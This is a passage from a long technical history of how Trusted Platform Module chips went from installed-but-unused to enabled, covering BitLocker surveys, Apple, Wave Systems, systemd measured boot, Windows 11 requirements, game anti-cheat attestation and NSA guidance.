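2,800 × 1.47% ≈ 41 computers encrypting with it

41 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.12% of all the computers

With only 41 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 2 percent. Sprague's estimate that 1 to 2 percent of all TPMs were in use matches this range only by coincidence, because Opswat's figure is a share of PCs with the right edition of Windows.

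Opswat's survey is the closest substitute for the missing count of BitLocker users. If a billion PCs were in service at the time, the survey's 0.12 percent would mean 1.2 million BitLocker users, near the bottom of the range of one million to fifteen million TPMs in use. This is weak evidence, because CIO does not explain how Opswat chose its 35,000 reports from the 50 million computers it covered. Some of the 41 may also have been using BitLocker without a TPM, which Windows 7 allowed with a USB stick once an administrator had changed a policy setting.

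Office Watch's *low use of bitlocker* objected that the headline figure of 98.53 percent non-use looked much worse than it was, because BitLocker was easy to use only on a PC with a TPM, and desktops and netbooks rarely had one. Opswat's own preliminary analysis partly supports this, since laptop users had a higher rate of use than average. But even if only a quarter of the 2,800 computers had a usable TPM, the rate of use among those would have been only about 6 percent.

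Leaving BitLocker off by default probably reduced its use more than restricting it to certain editions did, based on a rough calculation from the survey. If every PC in the sample had come with BitLocker and owners had used it at the same rate, about 515 would have been encrypting instead of 41, or 1.5 percent of the sample. If everyone who already had BitLocker had turned it on, the share would have been 8 percent. Microsoft later changed both the default and the edition restriction.

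Some people who wanted disk encryption chose TrueCrypt, a free program that comes first in Opswat's list of the five most common encryption products. TrueCrypt's developers had decided not to support the TPM because they thought an attacker with administrator rights or physical access to the computer could get around it. This is a poor argument against using the chip to protect a stolen laptop that is switched off, but the decision left TrueCrypt's users with no reason to turn their TPMs on.

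### Apple's unused chips

Apple had more control than Microsoft because it sold both the computers and the operating system. Its first Intel Macs, released in 2006, all had an Infineon TPM, so developers writing for those machines could count on the chip being there.

Amit Singh, a Google engineer who had written a book on the internals of Mac OS X, found that Apple did nothing with the TPM in its Macs. Neither Mac OS X nor the Mac's firmware contained the driver that a TPM needs, according to eWeek's *Researcher Finds Trusted Computing Chip in Apple Models* (2006). Singh also denied press reports that Apple protected its system with secret TPM keys. MacDailyNews' *Apple Mac OS X and Trusted Computing* (2006) quotes him as saying that there were no such keys and that "Apple simply does not use the TPM hardware". Singh wrote a driver so that owners could use the chip, for example to encrypt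 data that only their own Mac could decrypt.

Singh guessed that the chip had simply come with the circuit boards from Intel. Ross Anderson described four possible plans to eWeek: a later version of Mac OS X might use the chip, Apple might want to sell to customers such as the US military, application developers might use the chip directly, or Apple might want Macs to run Windows Vista as well. He thought the first and third made the most economic sense.

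Apple was already removing the chip by then. In *Re*, a post on a Mac developer's blog, Brockerhoff (2006) examined photographs of a disassembled MacBook Pro, then newly released. The circuit board had an empty space the size of the Infineon chip. Singh wrote in October 2006 that the newest models, including the Mac Pro, had no TPM.

Some accounts put the removal later, such as KuppingerCole, which wrote that Apple fitted TPMs from 2006 to 2009. But IT Business, writing in about 2009, said that no Mac since 2006 had included one, which matches Singh's account and the photographs. Apple most likely stopped fitting the chip within a year of introducing it, although older models may have stayed on sale longer.

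Brockerhoff had earlier proposed that Apple use the TPM to protect a hypervisor, a layer of software that would sit beneath Mac OS X and Windows and run them side by side. He gave up on the idea after seeing the photographs, because he doubted that Apple would build anything important into its next system that would not run on its newest machines. Outside developers also could no longer rely on every Intel Mac having the chip.

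The missing chip delayed at least one Apple sale. In December 2007, a buyer asked on Apple's mailing list for federal customers whether the current MacBook Pro had a TPM. His security office had blocked the purchase because a Defense Department memo of July 2007 required one. Schroeder (2007), in *Re*, replied by asking what value a TPM has "if it isn't used". A Mac from early 2006 would have met the requirement even though its chip did nothing, but the newer model didn't, although lacking the chip made it no less secure.

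### Wave Systems

Wave Systems had more reason than any operating system maker to get people to use the TPM, because its business depended on it. PC makers bundled its EMBASSY Trust Suite with new machines. The suite could set up the chip, store passwords, encrypt documents, and back up the TPM's exportable keys. In December 2007, Wave announced that it had shipped over 20 million copies, more than 16 million of them that year (Dark Reading, *Wave Systems Ships Over 20M*, 2007). The Trusted Computing Group put 2007 sales of PCs with TPMs at over 100 million, so Wave's software came with up to one in six of them.

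Wave Systems earned very little from each copy of its software. In its annual report for 2007, it reported revenue of $6.3 million and operating expenses of $25.8 million.

$6.3 million ÷ 16 million copies ≈ $0.39 per copy

Even 39 cents is too high, because the revenue included engineering work and support, and the count of 16 million copies left out the last weeks of the year. Dell alone accounted for 71 percent of revenue, and the chip maker Broadcom for another 11 percent. Most of Wave's revenue therefore came from small payments by manufacturers, although it planned to sell upgraded software and servers to the people and companies who bought the PCs. Wave acknowledged in the report that its products had "not yet attained widespread commercial acceptance".

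Wave lost about $56 million from 2005 to 2007, and its annual losses grew from $17.6 million to $20.0 million over that period. These losses are a better measure of its difficulties with the TPM than its accumulated deficit, which was $323.5 million at the end of 2007. Roughly $267 million of that deficit dates from before 2005. Wave was founded in 1988 and had previously developed its own security chip, the EMBASSY 2100, and the services to run it. It also owned most of a business that distributed video over the internet. According to the report, there was "substantial doubt" that the company could continue without raising more money.

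Wave's experience suggests that the chips sat idle for reasons besides a lack of software. Millions of Dell customers had a bundled program that could set up the TPM and put it to use. But like the chip, the program did nothing until someone chose to use it. It also competed with password managers and encryption programs that worked without the chip. A company with thousands of PCs also needed central management tools, which Wave sold separately.

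Wave survived for another eight years after that report, helped by customers such as PwC and BASF. For several of those years, it sold its claims on Dell's royalties for immediate cash. It then announced that it had taken out a loan to pay for its operations and hired an investment bank to look at its options. In January 2016, the company was still listed on Nasdaq, but it had until 8 February to reach the exchange's minimum market value of $35 million (Wave Systems, 2016).

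Within months, Wave Systems was in liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code. The trustee and an investment firm, ESW Capital, then asked for a reorganization under Chapter 11, and the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware agreed (*Order (I) Converting Chapter 7 Case to Chapter 11*). The court confirmed the plan on 26 August 2016, according to Wave Systems' *Request for Withdrawal Pursuant to Rule 477* (2016). The company's name remained in use a little longer, and a 2017 filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator, lists Wave and ESW Capital as bidders for Jive Software, a maker of workplace collaboration tools.

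### Linux

Linux had drivers and an open-source TPM library, TrouSerS, by 2010, but an administrator who wanted a measured boot had to put the parts together. Lacko and Švenda traced how this changed in systemd, the program that starts system services on Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora. As far as they know, no other Linux program of this kind supports measured boot with a TPM.

The researchers' tracing tool, TPMSpy, copies each command on its way to the TPM, so they do not have to trust the system they are observing. They used it to record 1,000 boots for each version of systemd from v245 to v258. Repetition matters because a machine that starts the same software must end up with the same PCR values every time. If a race between two services sometimes changed the order in which they extended a register, a sealed disk key would fail to unlock on some boots.

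These tests used NixOS, a distribution that makes it easy to rebuild old versions exactly, and recent releases of Ubuntu and Fedora. The results were then compared with systemd's documentation, which first described using the TPM in v248, in March 2021. The table shows what the documentation added from then on, and includes some components that are not part of systemd.

| Version | Measurements added to the documentation | Extra set-up needed? |
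|---|---|---|
| v248 | The boot loader systemd-boot extends PCR 8 | No, on machines that use this boot loader |
| v250 | The kernel's record of the files it opens (PCR 10) and the Shim loader (PCR 14) | Yes |
| v251 | The kernel's initial file system (PCR 9); systemd-boot moves to PCR 12 | No |
| v252 | Parts of a unified kernel image and the phases of start-up (PCR 11), system extensions (PCR 13) | Yes |
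| v253 | The key of an encrypted disk (PCR 15) | Yes |
| v254 | The machine's identity and its file systems (PCR 15) | Yes |
| v255 to v258 | None | – |

A unified kernel image combines the kernel, its settings and its initial file system in one file. Most of systemd's own measurements depend on such an image, but NixOS did not support these images until January 2024, more than a year after systemd v252 came out. Ubuntu 24 and Fedora 41 to 43 did not use them by default. On those systems, systemd's later services extended no registers, although the boot loader and the kernel did.

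TPMSpy recorded systemd v245 extending PCR 8, three versions before the documentation first mentioned it. Lacko and Švenda traced this to code from February 2016, which the systemd developers had released in v230 without announcing it. For almost five years, a company checking such a machine would have seen a measurement in PCR 8 and had to read the source code to find out where it came from.

The researchers also found measurements outside the main event log, where a verifier would normally look. On Fedora 43 with a unified kernel image, the log contained the early measurements in PCR 11 but not the later ones. The measurement of the disk key in PCR 15, which required a special kernel setting, was also missing. Since v255, systemd has recorded its later measurements in a separate file. Before that, it wrote them only to the general system journal. The kernel keeps its record of opened files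 in a third place, because that record can contain hundreds of entries and the main log has limited memory.

A server that replays only the main log will therefore calculate a different value for PCR 11 from the one in the quote. It may then reject a healthy laptop, or its administrator may configure it to ignore the register, along with any attack that shows up there. An administrator who knows about all three records can avoid this, but has to collect them from every machine.

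The same Fedora system also differed from the documentation in smaller ways. PCR 12 lacked the expected measurement of the kernel's settings, and only one of the two services that should have extended PCR 15 by default did so. Windows 11 with BitLocker showed a different pattern in PCRs 11 to 14, and Microsoft has published no comparable description of it.

The study covers what Linux systems do with a TPM, but it doesn't measure what share of the chips are in use. It also starts in 2020, long after most of the unused TPM 1.2 chips had shipped. Still, it shows how slowly software support arrived. Eighteen years after the first widely deployed chips, systemd's developers had only just begun to document what their software did with a TPM, and most of the useful measurements were still optional in 2025.

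### Drivers, speed and updates

Developers who did want to use the chip also had to handle differences between brands. Suciu and Carean (2010), in *Benchmarking the True Random Number Generator of TPM Chips*, blame the low popularity of the first TPMs partly on weak operating system support and incompatible drivers. Each manufacturer supplied its own library under its own file name. Programs could directly call the functions in the library from Sinosun, a Chinese maker, but Infineon's library used a different programming interface and required the company's own development kit. Wave sold toolkits to hide these differences, so some developers first licensed another company's software to use a free chip.

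Vista included a standard driver that worked with every brand of TPM 1.2, but the driver offered only low-level functions. Programmers had to assemble each command byte by byte from the specification. To get random numbers, for instance, a program had to send a command code, the message length and the number of bytes to return, then extract the result from the reply.

Suciu and Carean used this driver to test four TPMs from different makers, which behaved differently even on this simple task. The specification called for up to 2,048 random bytes per request, but only the Sinosun chip delivered that many. Infineon's stopped at 1,259, Intel's at 1,226 and Atmel's at 768. None of them reported an error when a program requested more. A program that didn't check how many bytes it had received could therefore treat the old contents of the rest of its buffer as random and use them to make a key,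 which an attacker might be able to guess.

The fastest chip, Infineon's, produced random numbers almost 30 times as fast as the slowest, Sinosun's. Intel's produced about 500 bytes per second. A slow TPM hardly affects BitLocker, because a 256-bit disk key is only 32 bytes long and the main processor does the encryption once the TPM has released a key at startup. Low speed would have been a bigger problem for a busy server that needed a TPM operation for every connection. The test covered only random numbers, on one chip of each brand, so it does not show how much the makers differed in signing or decrypting.

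Updates were a more serious problem for disk encryption, because a legitimate update could stop the TPM from releasing a sealed key. Microsoft told administrators to suspend BitLocker before installing firmware updates from the PC maker, TPM firmware updates, or other companies' programs that changed the start-up files. While BitLocker is suspended, the disk stays encrypted, but Windows stores an unprotected key on it that can unlock all the data. When the administrator resumes protection, BitLocker seals the disk key to the new measurements and erases the unprotected key.

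While BitLocker is suspended for a firmware update, a thief who steals the laptop can read the disk. If the administrator forgets to suspend it, the user has to enter a 48-digit recovery password the next time the PC starts. If this happened on 1% of a company's 30,000 laptops, 300 employees would be unable to work until the help desk found their passwords.

Updates from Microsoft's own service did not require any of this. Microsoft wrote both the updates and BitLocker, so it could make them work together, but it did not control PC makers' firmware.

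Some failures had no obvious cause. In *Re*, a post to a mailing list for university security staff, Thomas (2011) described trouble with BitLocker on Dell laptops at a college that had about 100 of them. Thomas traced the trouble to docking stations and the way Windows tracked changing hardware, but never found a solution, and the college bought another company's encryption program instead. This is only one case, but it shows why an IT department might give up on the chip even after turning it on.

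### Chromebooks

Google avoided most of these problems with its Chromebook laptops. The first went on sale in June 2011, three months before the conference at which nobody stood up for trusted computing. Acer and Samsung made them, but Google set the hardware requirements and supplied its own operating system and updates.

Every Chromebook had a TPM, and the software used it from the first boot, without the buyer having to find a firmware setting or choose an owner password. The TPM stores the lowest version number of the system software that the laptop will accept, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old version with a known flaw. It also protects the keys that encrypt each user's files. The firmware checks Google's signature on the operating system before starting it, and the users' keys do not depend on the system's exact hash, so a routine update does not lock anyone out.

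Google's developers had a much easier task than Microsoft's. Every machine they supported had a working chip, so they did not need a second method for machines without one. They also did not have to support older PCs or large companies that already used encryption software.

But controlling the whole machine was not enough, since Apple had nearly as much control over the Mac in 2006 and left its TPM unused. Google designed functions that needed the chip before the first Chromebook shipped, while Apple, if Singh's guess is right, simply received the chip with Intel's circuit boards.

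## How the chip came to be on by default, and what is still unused

Microsoft could not design every PC around the TPM, as Google had done with the Chromebook, so between 2012 and 2024 it removed most of the manual steps by changing Windows and the conditions it set for PC makers. By 2025, game publishers were going further and requiring players to have a working chip.

### Windows takes ownership

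Windows 8, released in October 2012, prepared a TPM automatically, without an administrator having to open a wizard. If the chip was on but had no owner, Windows generated an owner password and took ownership. If the chip was off, Windows could use the Physical Presence Interface to request that the firmware turn it on at the next restart. Somebody still had to press a key to approve the change unless the PC's maker had set NoPPIProvision.

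The manual procedure remained as a fallback. Microsoft still described the wizard, the restart and the firmware prompt in its guide for Windows 8 and 8.1.

Since a 2016 update to Windows 10, Windows has by default set a long random owner password when it automatically takes ownership of the chip, and then discarded the password. A company with 30,000 PCs no longer has to store 30,000 passwords, but an administrator who later needs the owner's powers may have to clear the chip to get them.

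### Separate controls in TPM 2.0

TPM 1.2 had one owner, and its two off settings applied to the whole chip. TPM 2.0 divides control among three *hierarchies*, each with its own password, secret seed for deriving keys, and on/off switch.

| Hierarchy | Who controls it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The PC's firmware | Protecting the firmware, clearing the chip, and turning the other two hierarchies on or off |
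| Storage | The owner, usually Windows or an IT department | Keys that protect disks and other data |
| Endorsement | Whoever is responsible for privacy | Keys that prove which TPM this is |

A TPM 1.2 that shipped turned off stayed off until somebody turned it on, but a TPM 2.0 turns on all three of its hierarchies at every full start. A program with the right password can turn a hierarchy off, but only until the next full start, so a manufacturer that wants one to stay off has to make the firmware turn it off every time.

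TPM 2.0 also has no separate step for taking ownership. The storage hierarchy's password starts empty, and the TPM accepts an empty password, so a program can create a storage root key immediately. If malware sets a password before the owner does, the firmware can clear it through the platform hierarchy.

Separate switches also let owners disable part of the chip, whereas opt-in made them choose all or nothing. The owner of a TPM 2.0 can turn off the endorsement hierarchy, which contains the identifying keys that worried privacy campaigners, and still use the chip to seal a disk key.

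### Firmware TPMs

These defaults have no effect if the PC never starts its TPM, which was a common problem with firmware TPMs. A setting in the firmware menu turns such a TPM on or off, and Windows finds no TPM when the setting is off.

From July 2016, Microsoft required new models of Windows PC to include TPM 2.0 and ship with it on. The rule applied to finished PCs, not to motherboards bought by people building their own PCs. In 2021, PC Gamer's *Asus is rolling out BIOS updates* reported that the TPM was off by default on most consumer platforms.

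According to NSA, firmware TPMs count as TPMs under the US Defense Department's purchasing rule, but software-only TPMs do not. NSA does not consider either firmware TPMs or separate TPM chips better in general. A thief is much less likely to be able to tap the connection to a firmware TPM, but firmware TPMs may be more exposed to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Separate chips often have stronger security certification and better protection against tampering.

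### Encryption during Windows set-up

In 2013, Microsoft introduced *device encryption* in Windows 8.1, a simplified form of BitLocker that turned on automatically during set-up. Even the basic edition of Windows had it, though that edition did not include full BitLocker. At first few PCs qualified, because Microsoft also required other hardware features, such as a particular low-power standby mode. Microsoft dropped most of these requirements in Windows 11 version 24H2, released in October 2024.

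Device encryption begins during set-up, when Windows encrypts the disk but leaves an unprotected key on it, as it does when an administrator suspends BitLocker. Once an administrator of the PC signs in with a Microsoft account or a company account, Windows saves a recovery key to that account, seals the disk key with the TPM and erases the unprotected key.

Someone who uses only a local account never reaches the second stage. The disk is encrypted and the TPM is on, but a thief can still read the data because the key is unprotected. A survey that counted encrypted disks without checking for unprotected keys would overstate how many a TPM protects.

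The new default applies to new PCs and fresh installations. Upgrading a PC from an earlier version does not turn on encryption, so the number of Windows 11 machines is a poor guide to the number of encrypted disks.

### Windows 11 and the chips that were off

In June 2021, Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0. Many people already had a PC with a suitable firmware TPM that was turned off. The announcement gave them a reason to turn it on without changing their hardware, so it was a kind of natural experiment.

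Users first had to recognise the setting, which they could easily miss if they looked for "TPM" in the firmware menu. PC Gamer listed the names it might have there, including PTT on Intel boards and PSP or fTPM on AMD boards.

Motherboard makers began to change the default within weeks. BetaNews' *ASUS BIOS update gives motherboards TPM 2.0 support ready for Windows 11* (2021) reported in August that Asus's latest firmware turned the TPM on automatically on Intel and AMD boards. TechSpot reported that ASRock had released similar updates, but Gigabyte and MSI had not. Tom's Hardware installed Asus's first firmware labelled as supporting Windows 11 on an Intel board and found that the TPM was still off by default.

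These updates were of limited help to people who already owned a board. Installing new firmware is generally harder and riskier than changing one setting, and someone able to do it could probably have found the setting too. The new default mattered more for boards shipped afterwards.

Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking business computers, published the largest surveys of the effect. The first came out around the release of Windows 11 in October 2021 and covered about 30 million PCs in 60,000 organisations, according to Neowin's *Huge survey of professional PCs shows majority just aren't ready*.

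Press reports of that survey contradict each other. HotHardware's *New Survey Confirms Over Half Of Business PCs Can't Install Windows 11* says that 52.55 percent of systems supported TPM 2.0, just over 29 percent failed the test, and 19 percent had no compatible TPM or had it turned off. TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses* says that over 19 percent failed and 28 percent had no compatible TPM or had it turned off. TechRadar is probably right, because Neowin also reports that 19.26 percent failed, and subtracting 52.55 and 19.26 from 100 leaves 28.19 percent, which matches TechRadar's last figure.

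Hypertext, a South African technology site, reported the 2022 results. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2023) gave Lansweeper's figures for 2023.

| Lansweeper survey | Workstation TPMs that met the requirement | Failed | Absent or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 52.55% | 19.26% | About 28% |
| 2022 | About 65% | Over 15% | 20% |
| 2023 | 74.80% | Just under 9% | 16.44% |

The last column combines PCs that have no TPM with PCs whose TPM only needs turning on. The "failed" group is presumably mostly older TPMs, such as version 1.2, which changing a setting cannot fix.

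If companies had mainly been turning on idle TPMs, the "absent or off" group should have shrunk faster than the "failed" group. In fact it shrank more slowly:

Failed: 19.26% → about 8.8%, a fall of roughly 55 percent

Absent or off: about 28.2% → 16.4%, a fall of roughly 42 percent

This suggests that companies mostly replaced machines instead of turning on the TPMs they had, which is also how Dochy explains the improvement. The test is rough because PCs with TPM 1.2 may have been older on average and due for replacement sooner, and because the machines in the survey changed from year to year.

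Windows 11's other requirements also confound the experiment. In 2021 only 44.4 percent of the workstations had a supported processor, fewer than had a suitable TPM. Turning on the TPM would not have made a PC with an unsupported processor eligible for the upgrade, so IT had little reason to do it.

Riverbed's *The State of Digital Experience* (2022) comes closer to separating the two groups. Riverbed, which sells monitoring software, examined nearly two million business devices and found that 79.25 percent met the TPM requirement, 10.71 percent needed an "upgrade" and 10.04 percent needed replacing. If "upgrade" meant turning the TPM on, about 200,000 devices, roughly half of those that fell short, had a usable TPM that was off. But Riverbed did not define the term, which could also cover machines that needed new TPM firmware.

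Virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, were much further behind. In Lansweeper's 2021 survey, 0.23 percent of virtual workstations had TPM 2.0 enabled, and 1.33 percent did a year later. A company that had moved its employees' desktops to a central server could have a TPM in every physical machine but almost none in the virtual machines where people worked.

### The AMD stutter

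As more people turned on their firmware TPMs, some users of AMD's Ryzen processors noticed that their PCs froze briefly at random. AMD's firmware TPM used the flash memory chip on the motherboard that also holds the PC's firmware. According to an AMD support notice, the TPM's exchanges with this chip sometimes took too long on certain systems, and the PC could pause until they finished.

AMD acknowledged the stuttering problem around 7 March 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Isolates Windows 11 and Windows 10 Performance Stuttering Issues to fTPM* (2022), and expected the first corrected firmware in early May. Guru3D explained that AMD supplied the fix to motherboard makers, who had to build it into updates for their own boards. Owners then had to find and install the right update.

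The first fixes therefore came about two months after AMD acknowledged the fault. How long users waited in total is less clear. Guru3D dates the trouble from January 2022, which would make the wait four months. Club386's *AMD acknowledges Ryzen fTPM stuttering, fix planned for May 2022* says rumours had been circulating for "the best part of 12 months" by March. If the earliest reports came from people testing Windows 11 in the summer of 2021, the wait was closer to ten months. Owners whose motherboard maker was slow to release an update waited even longer.

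AMD suggested using a separate TPM module in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Issues Fix and Workaround for Ryzen's fTPM Stuttering Issues* put the price at $20 to $170. The module also needed a 14-pin connector on the motherboard, according to TechSpot's *BIOS update for AMD PCs fixes fTPM-related performance issues*. Anyone who had encrypted a disk with the firmware TPM had to deal with the sealed key before switching.

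AMD's notice also covers Windows 10, so Windows 11 did not create the fault. Ryzen processors had been on sale since 2017, but the fault probably attracted little attention earlier because few owners had the firmware TPM turned on. When a security feature stays off until a rule requires it, many of its faults will appear only after the rule takes effect, when people can no longer turn the feature off without losing something.

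### Games that require the chip

Cheating in online games gave publishers a reason to require a working TPM. A cheat program that starts before the game's anti-cheat software can hide from it, and a check that runs only on the player's PC can falsely report that everything is fine. With remote attestation, a server can check a signed record of how the PC started.

Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that PC players of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* would need TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot from the public beta in October 2025. From the game's release on 14 November, Microsoft's servers would check both by remote attestation. Activision published instructions for the ten motherboard makers most common among its players, but some of those makers were still finishing firmware that attestation needed. Another Activision update that autumn explained that remote attestation might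 require newer firmware than a local check. A TPM that was turned on and passed other games' checks could therefore still fail this one.

Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) said most players would not need to change anything. In December, Activision extended the requirement to *Call of Duty: Warzone*.

Activision enforced the rule less strictly than it had announced. In September 2025 it said that players without the two features would not be able to play. In April, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) only warned players who failed the check that they would soon lose access to some parts of the games. In June, Activision put these players in a separate pool and limited them to one mode in each game. If one member's PC fails, the whole group of friends fails. Activision described the pool as small but gave no number.

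Some players failed remote attestation even though their firmware TPM was already on. Certain versions of AMD's firmware TPM could return an error during attestation until the owner updated the PC's firmware. This fault was different from the stutter, which AMD had fixed four years earlier.

Activision uses attestation much as Schoen feared banks would, but mainly to check two security settings, so it does not need a list of good hashes for every program on the PC. Unlike a bank in 2008, Activision could expect most of its customers to pass, so refusing the rest was practical.

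The clearest published figure for how many players have a working TPM comes from FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches. FACEIT's *Known issues with Anti Cheat Requirements* says that TPM 2.0 became mandatory for everyone on 25 November 2025. Dust2.us' *FACEIT announces major anti-cheat update* (2025) reported that 95 percent of players were already using both TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot. The share among all PC owners is probably lower, because FACEIT's players are unusually committed and other games had already asked many of them to change these settings.

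The best evidence of how quickly people will change a firmware setting concerns Secure Boot. EA_Leeuw, a community manager at the publisher Electronic Arts, reported in the post *Battlefield 6* that the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5 to 92.5 percent during the game's open beta.

(92.5 − 62.5) ÷ (100 − 62.5) = 30 ÷ 37.5 = 80%

If the same people played throughout, four in five of those who had it off turned it on. The true proportion may be lower, because players who gave up would have dropped out of the count. After release, only 1.5 percent of PC players still could not turn it on. The game's requirements also list TPM 2.0, but Electronic Arts was not yet enforcing that.

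Secure Boot, like a firmware TPM, usually has to be turned on in the firmware menu. The *Battlefield* figures therefore support the view that TPMs being off by default was a secondary obstacle in the years of TPM 1.2, and that people will turn a feature on when they want what it provides. But each player had one PC to change and wanted to play on it, whereas an IT department had thousands of PCs and users who had not asked for the change.

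Riot Games, the publisher of *League of Legends*, offered a reward instead. Its anti-cheat driver, Vanguard, had always started with Windows, which many players disliked. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) reported in June that players could now have Vanguard start only with the game if their PC had the latest version of Windows 11, TPM 2.0, Secure Boot and three other security features.

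The new mode depends on the TPM. Windows now records every driver it loads after start-up by extending a running hash in the TPM, as measured boot does for start-up code. When the game starts, Vanguard can use that record to check which drivers loaded while it was not running.

Riot's head of anti-cheat, Phillip Koskinas, estimated that 34.33 percent of players met all six conditions and that about 3 percent had incompatible hardware. The remaining 63 percent or so apparently had suitable hardware but lacked a required setting or version of Windows. Koskinas estimated that the share meeting all six conditions was rising by one to two percentage points a month. At that rate, everyone with suitable hardware would qualify in two and a half to five years.

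63 points ÷ 2 a month ≈ 32 months

63 points ÷ 1 a month = 63 months

A PC with a working TPM still fails Riot's test if it lacks any one of the other required features, so the share of PCs with their TPM off may be lower than 63 percent. Two of those features, VBS and HVCI, isolate parts of Windows from the rest and slightly slow down games, so many players deliberately leave them off.

Checking the settings has at least become easier. *Steam beta adds in-client TPM and Secure Boot status check* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a test version of Steam, the largest PC game store, began showing whether the TPM and Secure Boot were on, so players no longer had to restart into the firmware menu to find out.

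### NSA's list of uses

NSA's 2024 guidance for the US Defense Department shows how much of the TPM remained unused even after the department had required the chip for ten years. It sorts the chip's possible uses into those the department's configuration guides already require, those NSA recommends, and those that depend on products nobody yet sells.

| Status in November 2024 | Use | What it involves |
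|---|---|---|
| Required on many devices | Protecting login credentials | Encrypting them with a key that only the device's TPM can use |
| Required on many devices | Protecting stored data | Disk encryption, with or without a TPM |
| Recommended | Asset management | Identifying each device by a key in its TPM |
| Recommended | Checking deliveries | Comparing a new device with the maker's signed record of its parts |
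| Recommended | Monitoring start-up | Watching for unexpected changes in the measurements |
| Waiting for other products | Auditing software | Comparing measurements with hashes that vendors publish |
| Waiting for other products | Continuous checks | Using quotes to decide which devices may stay on the network |
| Waiting for other products | Automatic set-up of new devices | Checking a device and installing its software on first start |

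NSA confirms that an organisation can meet the requirement to protect stored data without using a TPM, for example with self-encrypting drives.

NSA also suggests using a hash of the endorsement key as a serial number for each device, and Windows has a command that displays the hash. Privacy campaigners had feared this use in the early 2000s, but their objection is much weaker here because the department owns the machines and already puts asset tags on them. The hash identifies a device but doesn't show what software the device has started, because an endorsement key cannot sign a quote.

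NSA did not require more of these uses because it thought some could make devices unavailable when a mission needed them. A laptop that locks its user out after a firmware update could be a far worse problem on a military operation than in an office.

Some provisioning work also remains. NSA found that TPMs still shipped without an identity key, so the department has to create one when it sets up each device. The platform certificate needed to check deliveries was available for some business PCs and servers, but buyers might have to ask for it when ordering. NSA also considers it necessary for TPMs to move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, and all of this work may have to be repeated when they do.

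### The position in 2026

By 2026, most Windows PCs in use probably had a TPM that was turned on and ready, and the largest gaps had moved from enabling the chip to making use of it.

| Rung | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present | About 97% of Riot's players had compatible hardware in June 2026 | Covers only players of Riot's games, and combines the TPM with other features |
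| On and provisioned | 74.80% of business workstations in 2023, and 95% of FACEIT's players in 2025 | The first figure is old, and the second covers an unusual group |
| Used for disk encryption | None in these surveys | Windows' default does not show how many disks a TPM protects |
| Used for remote attestation | A "small" pool of *Call of Duty* players who fail | No number, and no figure for companies |

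Windows 11 adoption is a more recent but indirect measure of the second rung. Neowin's *Valve* (2026) reported that the system had one billion users early in 2026, and Windows Central's *Windows 11 hits a new PC gaming milestone on Steam* (2026) reported that more than 70 percent of Steam users had it that June. Its share among businesses rose from about 34 percent at the start of 2025 to 60.1 percent that September, according to Dochy's *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (2025).

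These shares can be badly wrong as a count of working TPMs. Some people install Windows 11 on PCs that don't meet its requirements, which makes the share too high, but it can also be too low by much more. In Lansweeper's 2023 survey, 74.80 percent of workstation TPMs met the requirement, but only 8.35 percent of users had moved to Windows 11, so the market share would have understated the number of working TPMs by a factor of about nine.

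The most important unknown is how many disks are encrypted with a key sealed by a TPM, because disk encryption was the chip's main use in the years of TPM 1.2 and is now the default on new PCs. The figures from Lansweeper, Riverbed and the game publishers don't include this number. A reliable count would have to exclude disks that still carry an unprotected key and disks encrypted by other means.

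Remote attestation has reached ordinary PC owners through games, and every player who passes Activision's check has a TPM on the fifth rung, at least while playing. Companies still had no finished product for continuous checks when the NSA issued its 2024 guidance. Before a match, a game may therefore check how an employee's home PC started, while the same employee's work laptop connects to the office network without such a check.

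## How to count deployment time when installed does not mean in use

Companies either deployed the TPM in as little as two years or may still not have finished after more than twenty, depending on which event marks the end of deployment. A PC maker can stop counting once most of the machines it sells have the chip, but a company that wants to check its laptops over the network has to keep counting until a server is verifying their TPM quotes.

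### Six possible end dates

First shipment is a single event, but each of the other end dates depends on a chosen share, *q*, such as 50 or 90 percent.

| End date | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| First shipment | A customer has received a machine with the feature |
| Share of new sales | A share *q* of the machines now being sold have it |
| Share of the installed base | A share *q* of all machines in service have it |
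| Switched on | A share *q* of all machines in service have it on and provisioned |
| In use | A share *q* of all machines in service run software that relies on it |
| Remotely checkable | A share *q* of all machines in service can prove their state to a server that is ready to verify it |

Two of these dates are comparable only if they use the same *q* and the same group of machines. Many published figures use a different group. Sprague's 1 to 2 percent is a share of TPMs, and Opswat's 1.47 percent is a share of PCs that had BitLocker, so neither is a share of all PCs in service.

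The installed base lags behind new sales because people keep their old machines. If every PC lasts exactly *L* years, sales are steady, and all makers add the chip on the same day, then a share *q* of all PCs has the chip after *q* × *L* years. With a four-year life, half of all PCs have the chip after two years and 90 percent after 3.6 years. With an eight-year life, reaching the same shares takes 4 and 7.2 years.

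American medicine has had the same problem with electronic health records. A 2009 law paid doctors for "meaningful use" of a certified system, so owning one was not enough. According to *Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation*, use of these records in primary care offices rose from 22 percent in 2009 to 40 percent in 2012. But only 27 percent of the office-based physicians who planned to apply for the money had a system that could meet the first stage of the requirements. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* forecasts the spread of successive levels of function instead of using a single adoption date.

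### The assimilation gap

Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, gave a name to the difference between buying a technology and using it. Their *assimilation gap* is the difference between the curve of cumulative acquisitions and the curve of cumulative deployments across a population of potential adopters. If *A*(*t*) companies have acquired the technology by time *t* and *D*(*t*) have deployed it, the gap at that moment is:

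G(*t*) = A(*t*) − D(*t*)

Fichman and Kemerer derived their measure from the two curves as a whole. It is larger when a typical company takes longer to deploy the technology after acquiring it.

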